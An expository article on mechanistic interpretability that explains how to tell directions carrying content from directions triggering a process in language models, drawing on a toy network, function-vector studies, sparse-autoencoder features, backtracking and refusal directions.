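# Telling process-encoding directions apart from content-encoding directions in neural networks

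## What it means for a direction to carry content or to trigger a process

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent and how they produce its output. For language models, the usual unit of analysis is the *direction*, a fixed pattern across the thousands of numbers that make up the model's internal state at a given moment.

A direction may carry a piece of information, such as "Paris", or trigger a computation, such as "give the capital of whatever country the text names". A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" may well use both kinds of direction, and interfering with either can change the answer. So showing that a direction affects the output isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

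### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer reads the stream, in the sense that it multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, and then adds its own result back in. Writing h for the stream and ℓ for the layer number:

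h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

Because layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until another layer cancels it.

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes one position at a time. In the simplest design, each of its neurons outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. That threshold lets a network compute "if A and B, then C", which addition alone cannot do.

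Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. Elhage and colleagues point out that which positions a head reads from is separable from what information it moves. A direction that the query or key matrix reads changes the source position, while a direction that the value matrix reads changes what the head moves.

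After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

### Where directions come from

A direction is a vector v in the same space as the residual stream. Steering means changing the residual stream activation h to h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength.

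Researchers often find candidate directions by subtraction. For a concept such as "Jupiter", *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) takes the model's activation on the word and subtracts a baseline. For a task such as naming antonyms, Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, averages the activations on prompts that contain correct worked examples and subtracts the average on prompts without any. Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions in that dictionary are called SAE features.

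None of these methods can establish whether a direction carries content or triggers a process, because they use the same subtraction to isolate a direction for a planet as for a task.

### Adding the direction and varying the input

Suppose a model applies an operation f, such as naming a country's capital, to an *operand* x, such as France. The model's answer is f(x). We can find out what a direction does by adding it to the model's state on many prompts and observing how its effect changes with the prompt.

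An *answer direction* pushes the model toward the same output on every prompt. For example, the "Paris" direction raises the score of "Paris" whether the prompt is about France, Italy or Japan. An *operand direction* replaces the item the prompt asks about. If it replaces France with China, the model answers "Beijing" when asked for the capital and "Chinese" when asked for the language. Both are *content directions*, since each carries a particular piece of information. A *process direction* makes the model apply a function f to whatever item x the prompt contains, so adding the "name the capital" direction should produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy.

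A toy network makes this exact. Its state holds five numbers. F is 1 if France is in the input and I is 1 if Italy is. The number g is a gate, and p and r start at zero. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. One later layer computes

p = p + ReLU(F + g − 1.5)

r = r + ReLU(I + g − 1.5)

and the logits are Paris = p and Rome = r.

With France in the input and the gate g at 0, the first sum is 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the layer adds nothing and both logits stay at 0. Setting g to 1 raises the sum to 0.5, which gives Paris a logit of 0.5 and leaves Rome at 0. The same change with Italy in the input gives Rome 0.5 and Paris 0. Adding 1 to p gives Paris for both countries.

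| Change to the state | France, gate at 0 | Italy, gate at 0 | France, gate at 1 | Italy, gate at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | neither | neither | Paris 0.5 | Rome 0.5 |
| Set g to 1 | Paris 0.5 | Rome 0.5 | Paris 0.5 | Rome 0.5 |
| Add 1 to p | Paris 1 | Paris 1 | Paris 1.5 | Paris 1, Rome 0.5 |
| Put Italy in (F = 0, I = 1) | neither | neither | Rome 0.5 | Rome 0.5 |

In the bottom row, with the gate at 1, putting Italy in gives "Rome" whichever country the prompt named, just as an answer direction for "Rome" would. Only the columns with the gate at 0 distinguish the operand direction from an answer direction, because there the change has no effect. A fair test therefore has to vary the task as well as the item.

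The gate's effect also depends on its strength. With France in the input and g raised to 3, the logits are 2.5 for Paris and 1.5 for Rome. Once g is above 1.5, increasing it further raises both logits by the same amount, so the gate acts as a general push towards capitals.

### The same test in real models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, ran the operand version of the test. It swapped a direction for "France" with one for "China" inside the model, on prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The same swap made the model answer with China's capital, language and continent. A direction that encoded a particular answer could not do this, because a fixed push towards "Beijing" would be wrong for the question about language.

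The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each. The answer that fitted the new item ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original item's direction was only weakly present initially. Results were best for countries and poor for number words.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, varied both the item and the operation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, they found groups of SAE features that tend to be active together, such as one for China and another for "capital city". On a prompt about China's capital, switching off the China group changed the model's output from "Beijing" to "Madrid", "Warsaw" and "Rome". The model still performed the operation of naming a capital, but no longer applied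 it to China. Switching off the capital group made "China" and other words that were not capitals more likely.

Deng and colleagues then switched off one group and amplified another. Changing the country gave the predicted new answer 96% of the time, changing the question (from capital to currency, for example) 93%, and changing both at once 90%. The researchers had picked the country groups partly for behaving this way when switched off, which makes the high rates less surprising, though the steering prompts used a new wording. The results for verbs were much worse. Changing the verb worked 48% of the time and changing the operation 23%, and steering towards synonym, antonym or past tense never worked.

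Despite that failure, the model may still have a process for antonyms, because a process can be spread across several components. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found a single neuron active on every prompt of a task about US state capitals, but no single feature that stood for "antonym" in every case. Suppose the toy gate were two numbers, each supplying 0.5 of the push. Adding either one alone would leave both logits at 0, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither did anything.

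In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) switched the operation Claude 3.5 Haiku performed from antonym to synonym by changing a group of features. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, suppressed the antonym features, and put in synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. The operation swap started to work at about four times the features' normal activation, and they used six times.

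### A role depends on what reads the direction

In the toy network, g is a gate only because the later layer combines it with F and I. Without that layer, g has no effect. If we add a third output word, "capital", whose logit equals g, the direction that carries g becomes an answer direction for the unembedding while remaining a process direction for the later layer. The terms "process" and "content" therefore describe a direction together with the components downstream of it.

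Real models show the same dependence. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models a few facts about which points in a small graph connect to which, and changed only the question. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same push on one attention head affected a later head more than twice as much under one question as under the other (0.0238 versus 0.0107 per unit of push). They also built a vector for "read fact 2 instead of fact 1" and added it at an early layer of two larger models. Although the written instruction still asked for fact 1, the models answered from fact 2, and the same later heads responded to different facts than before.

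The reader can also be an attention head's query or key. Lindsey and colleagues found that their antonym features seemed to work partly by changing where heads attend. Their tracing method could not capture this effect because it holds attention fixed.

Because computations happen in steps, one word often has two roles. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku first arrives at Texas and then at Austin. Texas is both the answer to the first step and the input to the next. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In the sum (4 + 5) * 3, the features for "4 + 5" push the model towards saying "9" and also serve as input to the multiplication that gives 27.

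A model may have separate directions for the same idea in different roles. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, uses X for a feature that detects a property and say(X) for a feature that makes the model produce it.

A single vector can also both carry content and trigger a process, and then the distinction is a matter of degree. If we add 1 to g and c to p in the toy network, with the gate starting at 0, Paris leads Rome by c + 0.5 for France and c − 0.5 for Italy. The average of the two leads, c, measures the constant push towards one answer, and half their difference, 0.5, measures the part that depends on the input. With c = 0.2, the network still answers "Rome" for Italy. With c = 0.6, it answers "Paris" for both countries, so recording only the top answer would hide the gate's effect.

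Function vectors show something like this mixture. They are extracted from worked examples and make a model perform the demonstrated task in other contexts. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, describe them as triggering a procedure that the model itself carries out. But when they converted their country-to-capital vector directly into vocabulary scores, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. The vector favours capitals in general and also leads the model to the right one for a given country.

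### What a readout can miss

Many tools for inspecting a model translate its internal state into a list of words. In the toy network, with France in the input and g at 1, applying the unembedding just before the later layer gives 0 for both logits. The value of g has already determined that the answer will be "Paris", but g doesn't correspond to any word.

Nadaf reports such a gap in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a country-to-capital vector at layer 4 brought accuracy to 88%. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding to intermediate layers, placed the right capital among its top ten words for at most 7.8% of inputs, even with steering. The true gap may well be smaller, because a steered answer counted if the capital appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens had to find the capital's first token. If plans or goals work more like gates than like answers, they could also be missing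 from the lens's top words.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between information that someone can decode from a network and information that later computation uses. Decoding information does not establish that the network uses it. Even if a readout correctly lists the concepts "spider", "legs" and "eight", it does not show which is the operand, which belongs to the question and which is the answer.

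## Function vectors: directions that make a model perform a task

Given the text "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →", a language model will usually continue with "Cairo", although nothing in the prompt states the task. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2023 two groups independently found that they could take part of a model's internal state from such a prompt, insert it into a prompt without examples, and get the model to perform the task. Todd and colleagues called what they inserted a function vector, while Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, called theirs a task vector. Later studies of directions that trigger a task build on these two papers.

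### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues start with 100 prompts for a task, each containing ten correct examples and a new query. They keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. For every attention head j, they record the output at the last token, where the model is about to answer, and average it over the prompts to get ā(j, t) for task t.

Next they shuffle the answers among the examples, which gives prompts like "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Egypt →". The model does worse on these. On 25 shuffled prompts per task, they replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measure how far the right answer recovers:

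effect(j, prompt) = P(right answer, with head j's output set to ā(j, t)) − P(right answer)

Averaging this over the shuffled prompts for each task, and then over tasks, gives the head's *average indirect effect*. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, even the most influential of the 448 heads raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05. So Todd and colleagues took the ten heads with the largest effects and added up their averages:

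v(t) = sum of ā(j, t) over the ten chosen heads

This sum is the function vector for task t. The heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. The paper uses more heads for larger models, up to 100 in Llama 2 70B. It applies the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

A shuffled prompt about capitals still shows that the answers are capitals, so the comparison favours heads that help match each country to its own capital. But the final sum includes everything those heads wrote on the correct prompts, with nothing subtracted. If they also wrote information about the type of answer or the layout of the prompt, that information stays in the vector.

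### Replacing the whole state

Hendel and colleagues run the model on examples followed by an arbitrary query and an arrow, such as "Plum →", and save the entire residual stream at the final arrow after some layer L. They then run the model on a new query and an arrow, without examples, and replace the arrow's state at layer L with the saved one.

Since the saved state comes from a prompt about plums, it can't contain the answer for "Corn". The later layers have to read the new query from its own position and compute the answer. Across 18 tasks and seven models, inserting the saved state kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. Without examples or the inserted state, they reached 10–20%. On some tasks, accuracy fell much more than the average suggests. For example, Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish with 76% accuracy from examples and 26% from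 the task vector.

The inserted state can also override examples in the prompt. When Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B examples of turning verbs into the past tense but inserted the task vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Overwriting the state shows that a saved state is enough to specify the task, but the saved state contains everything the model held at that position. A function vector isolates the contribution of a few heads. When Todd and colleagues added the average of the whole state to GPT-J, accuracy without examples was 9.5%, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. The average may have done so much worse than Hendel's saved states because Todd and colleagues added it to the existing state, while Hendel replaced the existing state.

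### Results without examples and in ordinary text

The 57.5% is an average over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English to French, past tense and plurals. Without the vector, GPT-J's accuracy on the same prompts was 5.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. All these figures exclude queries that the model got wrong when given ten examples, so they measure how much of its in-context ability the vector recovers. In GPT-J, the vector hardly improved accuracy on a few tasks, including synonyms and naming an athlete's sport.

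The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with an antonym 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5%. With the capital vector, it completed "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit" with the capital 70.4% of the time, up from 23.2%. After "A couple years ago I visited Mongolia, and", it wrote "I was in Ulaanbaatar". The past-tense vector did much worse on "When I think of x, I usually", at 16.1%. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted if it appeared in the first five generated tokens, or the first ten for capitals.

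A single vector that makes a model answer "Ulaanbaatar" for Mongolia and "Rome" for Italy passes the basic test for a process direction. Todd and colleagues considered whether such vectors could simply be fixed offsets between related words. The antonym vector can't be, because it works in both directions. If adding a fixed offset v turned "big" into "small", adding v again would have to turn "small" back into "big". Then 2v = 0, so v would be zero and the two words would be the same. Similarly, a "next item" vector made GPT-J answer "Monday" for Sunday and "a" for z.

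### Rebuilding the vector from its words

A function vector might also work by raising the scores of a fixed list of words. Even then, the answer could change with the prompt. For example, if a vector raised the scores of all capitals equally, the model's own association between Egypt and Cairo could still give Cairo the highest score when the prompt mentions Egypt.

To test this, Todd and colleagues converted each function vector directly into probabilities over GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They then used optimisation to find one new vector that matched the probabilities of the top 100 tokens and another that matched those of the full vocabulary. They applied each new vector in place of the function vector.

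| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, capitalisation and French, vectors built from the top 100 words recovered almost nothing, so the original vectors don't work just by promoting the words they most resemble. The vector for capital cities might, because a vector built from 100 words still reached 58.1%, although that figure varied a lot between runs.

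The high scores for antonyms and French in the last column may only mean that the optimisation nearly recovered the function vector. GPT-J computes its scores for all 50,000 words from a state of 4,096 numbers, so a vector that matched them all exactly would have to point in almost the same direction as the original. It is unclear why capitals did worse with all the words than with 100.

### Combining vectors

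Some tasks have two parts. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model could pick the first or the last item, and then either copy it or name its capital. The four combinations give Italy, Rome, France and Paris. Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors for three of these tasks and calculated the fourth:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

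The arithmetic works if each vector is the sum of a part s that selects the item and a part o that specifies the operation. In that case

(s_last + o_copy) + (s_first + o_capital) − (s_first + o_copy) = s_last + o_capital

They repeated this for other operations and compared each composed vector with one extracted directly from examples of the combined task. The table gives accuracy on the last item of a list.

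| Operation | GPT-J, ten examples | GPT-J, extracted vector | GPT-J, composed vector | Llama 2 70B, ten examples | Llama 2 70B, extracted vector | Llama 2 70B, composed vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
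| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

For capitals, the composed vector beat a prompt with ten examples in both models, but in the mid-sized Llama 2 13B it scored 37%, half the extracted vector's score. Composition failed for French in all three models. The extracted vector also did poorly on that task, so the problem may be that no single vector of this kind captures "translate the last item", rather than the arithmetic. In GPT-J, composition was also weak for antonyms, plurals and the past tense.

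The part that selects the last item is also a process direction, because it changes which country the model uses as input without encoding any particular country. Mohapatra and Bassett's vector for reading a different fact had a similar effect.

### Vectors from different formats

Todd and colleagues tested their vectors on 20 other layouts for questions and answers. Without examples, GPT-J averaged 40.0% accuracy with the vector and 6.2% without it. All 20 layouts used open-ended questions, but *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) also included multiple choice. It tested seven relations, such as antonym and cause to effect, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple-choice questions in English.

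They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90. So most of what these vectors contained related to the format. This is less surprising because the extraction method subtracts nothing. Even the three heads that mattered in all the formats produced nearly unrelated outputs for open and multiple-choice questions.

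Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. They used *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience:

1. Record a head's output on each of 1,050 prompts, and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs.
2. Make a second table that has a 1 wherever two prompts show the same relation, whatever their format, and a 0 everywhere else.
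3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two tables. A high score means that the head's outputs are more alike when the relation is the same.

They called the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs a *concept vector*. The method doesn't measure whether a head affects the answer, and it selected almost entirely different heads from those used to build function vectors. In the four models they tested, the top 20 heads from each method had between zero and four in common.

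To compare the two kinds of vector, they wrote prompts that mixed antonym examples with English-to-French examples. Given the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the first token of the French "salé" and 2% to the antonym "sweet". They then added an antonym vector and recorded which tokens gained the most probability.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
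| --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore still triggered the antonym operation, but in French. The multiple-choice vector mainly promoted a bracket, which is part of the answer format and would be the same for any query, so in that respect it was an answer direction.

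The concept vectors favoured "sweet" in all three cases. In a version with Spanish words, an antonym concept vector from English prompts made Spanish antonyms more likely, so the vectors didn't simply encode "English antonym".

However, concept vectors had very little effect on prompts without examples. They could strengthen a task that was already present in the prompt, but couldn't start one. This could happen if the vectors push a gate only part of the way to its threshold and the examples have to supply the rest. Opiełka and colleagues consider another possible explanation, that the concept heads belong to a backup mechanism that ordinary in-context learning doesn't need.

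### Language and instructions

The language information in a function vector seems quite vague. Opiełka and colleagues found that, in the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed them towards French translations almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did.

Translation vectors behave similarly. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted them from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish examples in three small models. Each vector moved correct translations up the model's ranking in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Removing the direction from the model's state made translation worse in several languages but changed scores on general benchmarks by at most one or two points.

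A word that moves from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large gain, so a better rank doesn't necessarily mean a correct translation. Laiyk and colleagues also report that six to eight of the top ten heads were the same for every language pair. This overlap is weaker evidence for a shared translation process, because Todd and colleagues found that largely the same heads matter for tasks as different as giving antonyms and naming capitals.

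Describing a task in words instead of showing examples produces another kind of function vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the extraction method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They replaced the shuffled examples with text that gave no information about the task: random tokens, passages of real text, or instructions for a different task. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%.

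The models mostly used different attention heads for instructions than for examples. Seven heads were in the top 20 for both in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and four were in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Adding both vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they contain different information. But in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector. Davidson and colleagues also can't rule out a common representation that their method doesn't find.

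### How much of a function vector is process

Todd and colleagues measured how much the capital vector raised the log-probability of individual words in GPT-J, which helps to separate its general push towards capitals from the push that depends on the country. When the query was South Africa, the first token of "Pretoria" rose by 4.7, while "London" rose by 1.3 and "Paris" by 1.0. When it was Syria, "Damascus" rose by 4.9, and "London" and "Paris" by a little over 2. The general push is therefore considerably smaller. If the vector only promoted a fixed list of words, it would have favoured London and Paris, which are among its own top words.

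However, the operation is broader than its label. The vector seems to make the model name important cities in a country, and the capital usually comes first. For South Africa, the beginnings of "Johannesburg" and "Durban" also rose by about 4, as did the beginning of "Aleppo" for Syria.

The general part is smaller for antonyms. When the query was "static", "flexible" rose by 3.8 and "dynamic" by 3.7, but "counterpart", one of the words the vector itself most resembles, rose by 0.4.

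A single vector also fails to convey some simple rules. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-7B examples that swapped the case of letters in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b". With the examples in the prompt, the model was always right. Task vectors for one direction gave 91% accuracy for lower to upper case and 99% for upper to lower. The vector for the two-way task gave only 55%, because the model output the right letter but in nearly random case.

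Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, this amounts to multiplying the query by a matrix W whose outputs are all multiples of one vector. If W turns x into y and y back into x, then y = cx and x = cy for some number c, so c² = 1 and y must equal x or −x. They suggest this is why copying (98%) and antonyms (73%) still worked in both directions.

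The argument can't be the whole explanation, because the real model capitalises 26 different letters well, and a matrix of that kind couldn't do that either. But the failure on two-way tasks suggests that these vectors can select an operation more easily than convey a rule for choosing between two operations.

Function vectors for antonyms and translation are therefore mainly process directions, while the vector for capitals is more of a mixture of process and content. All of them also carry traces of the prompts they came from, and with multiple-choice prompts those traces can dominate the output. Subtracting a baseline, as Nadaf did, may remove some of these traces. For the best tasks, moving a baseline-subtracted vector from one prompt wording to another lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, though none of the eight wordings was multiple-choice.

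## Directions that detect something and directions that change what the model does

Researchers often name a direction after the text that activates it, but that text doesn't necessarily show how increasing the direction will change the model's output. For example, increasing an SAE feature that is active on words like "primary" may not make the model write about primary things, even though researchers may expect it to.

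An SAE has separate weights for detecting a feature and for writing it. The encoder multiplies the model's state by one vector to compute how active the feature is. The decoder multiplies that activation by another vector to rebuild the state. Steering adds the decoder's vector to the state, so we can't tell how steering will affect later layers just from which text activates the feature.

### Input scores and output scores

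Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two properties separately. For each feature, they applied the logit lens to its decoder vector and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens (list K). They then took up to 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active and collected the most activating token from each (set T).

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in K) / (number of tokens in T)

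For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increased the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature. They found the token in K that the model now ranked highest, with rank r and probability p, and calculated

P = (1 − r / vocabulary size) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

The vocabulary is so large that the first factor is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, so the output score is roughly the probability that the steered model gives to the highest-ranked token on the list.

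| Feature | Layer (of 26) | Input score | Output score | Text under steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "primary" | 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | "school school school" |
| "engineers" | 11 | 0.76 | 0 | no visible effect |
| "contact" | 18 | 0.87 | 0.22 | "the lenses of the lenses" |
| "profile" | 19 | 0.02 | 0.73 | "a profile picture in your profile" |
| "hair" | 22 | 0 | 0.81 | "her hair a mess" |

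The "hair" feature is an answer direction. At moderate strength, it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, and at high strength, the model repeated "hair". The "primary" feature works more like an operand direction. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified it, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The output score didn't capture this effect because it only covers words like "primary", so a score near zero doesn't mean a feature has no influence on the output.

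The "contact" feature scored fairly high on both measures because "lenses" was further down its list. Other features with high input scores also tended to promote words that often appear alongside their top word, such as "term" for "long".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between usually scored low on both.

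We might expect to find process directions in those middle layers, and a process direction could easily get two low scores. Suppose a feature makes the model give the antonym of a word. The prompt "In my experience," contains no word to reverse. The right answer would also differ from prompt to prompt, so no fixed list of 20 tokens could include them all. The feature might be active on the arrow or colon before an answer, and those tokens wouldn't be on the list either.

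But many other kinds of feature would also score low. A feature might stand for an idea that no single token expresses, work only together with another feature, or have no effect on later layers. The logit lens may also give a misleading list in layers far from the output. To find out whether a low-scoring feature is a process direction, we still have to add it to the model's activations on prompts that vary both the item and the task.

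### Predicting which features steer

Output scores help find features that promote particular words. Arad and colleagues counted how many words from a feature's list appeared in 20 generated tokens. The average was 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. This comparison is partly circular because the score and the count use the same list.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering, provides a more independent test. A language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the intended concept. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to lower ratings from the original benchmark. Asking for the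 concept in the prompt scored over 1.07.

Later work found that detection can be a better guide to steering than these results suggest. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They looked for features whose activity matched a tag such as "baseball", then steered with them. On several sites, the features did about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. Also using the output score to select features made only a modest difference.

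The two studies may disagree because they define detection differently. Arad and colleagues look at the single token that activates a feature most, which favours features that respond to a particular word. Jørgensen and Hansen measure how much of a whole post activates the feature, which favours features for a topic. A model that represents its text as being about baseball is likely to keep writing about baseball, so increasing a baseball feature should have the expected effect. Jørgensen and Hansen's method may not help to find a process direction, since a tag describes what a post is about.

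In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, without running the model, how much steering a feature needs. They measured the smallest dose that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose decoder vectors had close neighbours usually needed smaller doses. The rank correlation between this crowding and the dose was −0.55 in the best case, layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and −0.29 at layer 20 of the 2B model. Crowding was almost useless for predicting the exact dose.

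Khan and colleagues suggest that increasing one feature also increases its neighbours. If two decoder vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity c, adding α times one of them moves the state by αc along the other. Part of the effect that seems to come from one feature may therefore come from its neighbours.

### A direction that only one model uses

Models trained to reason at length often stop and reconsider, typically starting with "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a direction that triggers this backtracking. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is the same model after further training on reasoning.

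Ward and colleagues gave a base model and a reasoning model the same reasoning text, which the reasoning model had written. At layer 10, they averaged each model's activations over a window roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, then subtracted that model's average over the whole text. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Either vector, including the one from the base model's activations, made the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither made the base model backtrack.

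So the base model already contained the direction, but the direction caused backtracking only in the reasoning model. As with the gate in the toy network, the effect depends on how later layers use the direction.

The direction was also a poor detector of backtracking. It was present in much of the reasoning model's text, including places with no backtracking, and some backtracking occurred without it. A researcher looking for activity that coincides with backtracking would probably have overlooked it. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several directions that combine to trigger backtracking, which would also explain why adding small amounts of it had little effect.

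The main measure of backtracking was a count of "wait" and "hmm", which became less accurate under strong steering. GPT-4o judged 63% of the flagged sentences to be backtracking without steering, and 48% at the highest steering strength. The direction may therefore increase the use of these words somewhat more than it increases backtracking.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so judging a request harmful and refusing it usually occur together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by looking at cases where the model made mistakes. At the last token of the user's request, the model's state mostly reflected whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, it mostly reflected whether the model would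 refuse. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its state at the earlier position resembled its states for other harmless requests, while its state at the later position resembled its states for other refusals.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer on harmless requests to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

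The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence, because a general push towards refusing would have favoured "No". The harmfulness direction seems to carry a judgement that the model can use for different tasks, much as the "France" direction worked for questions about both capitals and languages. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No", the correct answer, is also a typical way to begin a refusal. The direction could therefore have produced "No" even if the model's judgement had changed.

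### Vectors trained for their effect

Researchers can also find a direction without looking for anything that activates it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) started with a vector of zeros at one layer and used reinforcement learning to adjust it until the model solved more maths problems. They kept the rest of the model fixed and repeated the process at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Vectors at many layers improved accuracy by similar amounts but worked in different ways.

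Only the unembedding comes after the vector at Qwen's last layer, so the vector can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. It mainly promoted "To" as the first word of the answer. This one vector closed more than half of the gap in accuracy between the original model and one with full training.

The vector one layer earlier did better, and part of its effect passed through the last layer's MLP. Besides "To", it promoted words that continue the working, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and symbols that begin a comment in Python code. It worked while barely changing which positions the attention heads attended to. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at every position, so a head passes on the same contribution from it wherever the head attends.

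By the time the effect of an earlier layer's vector reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained there, so the earlier vectors didn't simply turn into the later ones. At the end of the model, the average effects of all the earlier vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, but their similarity to the effect of the last layer's vector was only about 0.21.

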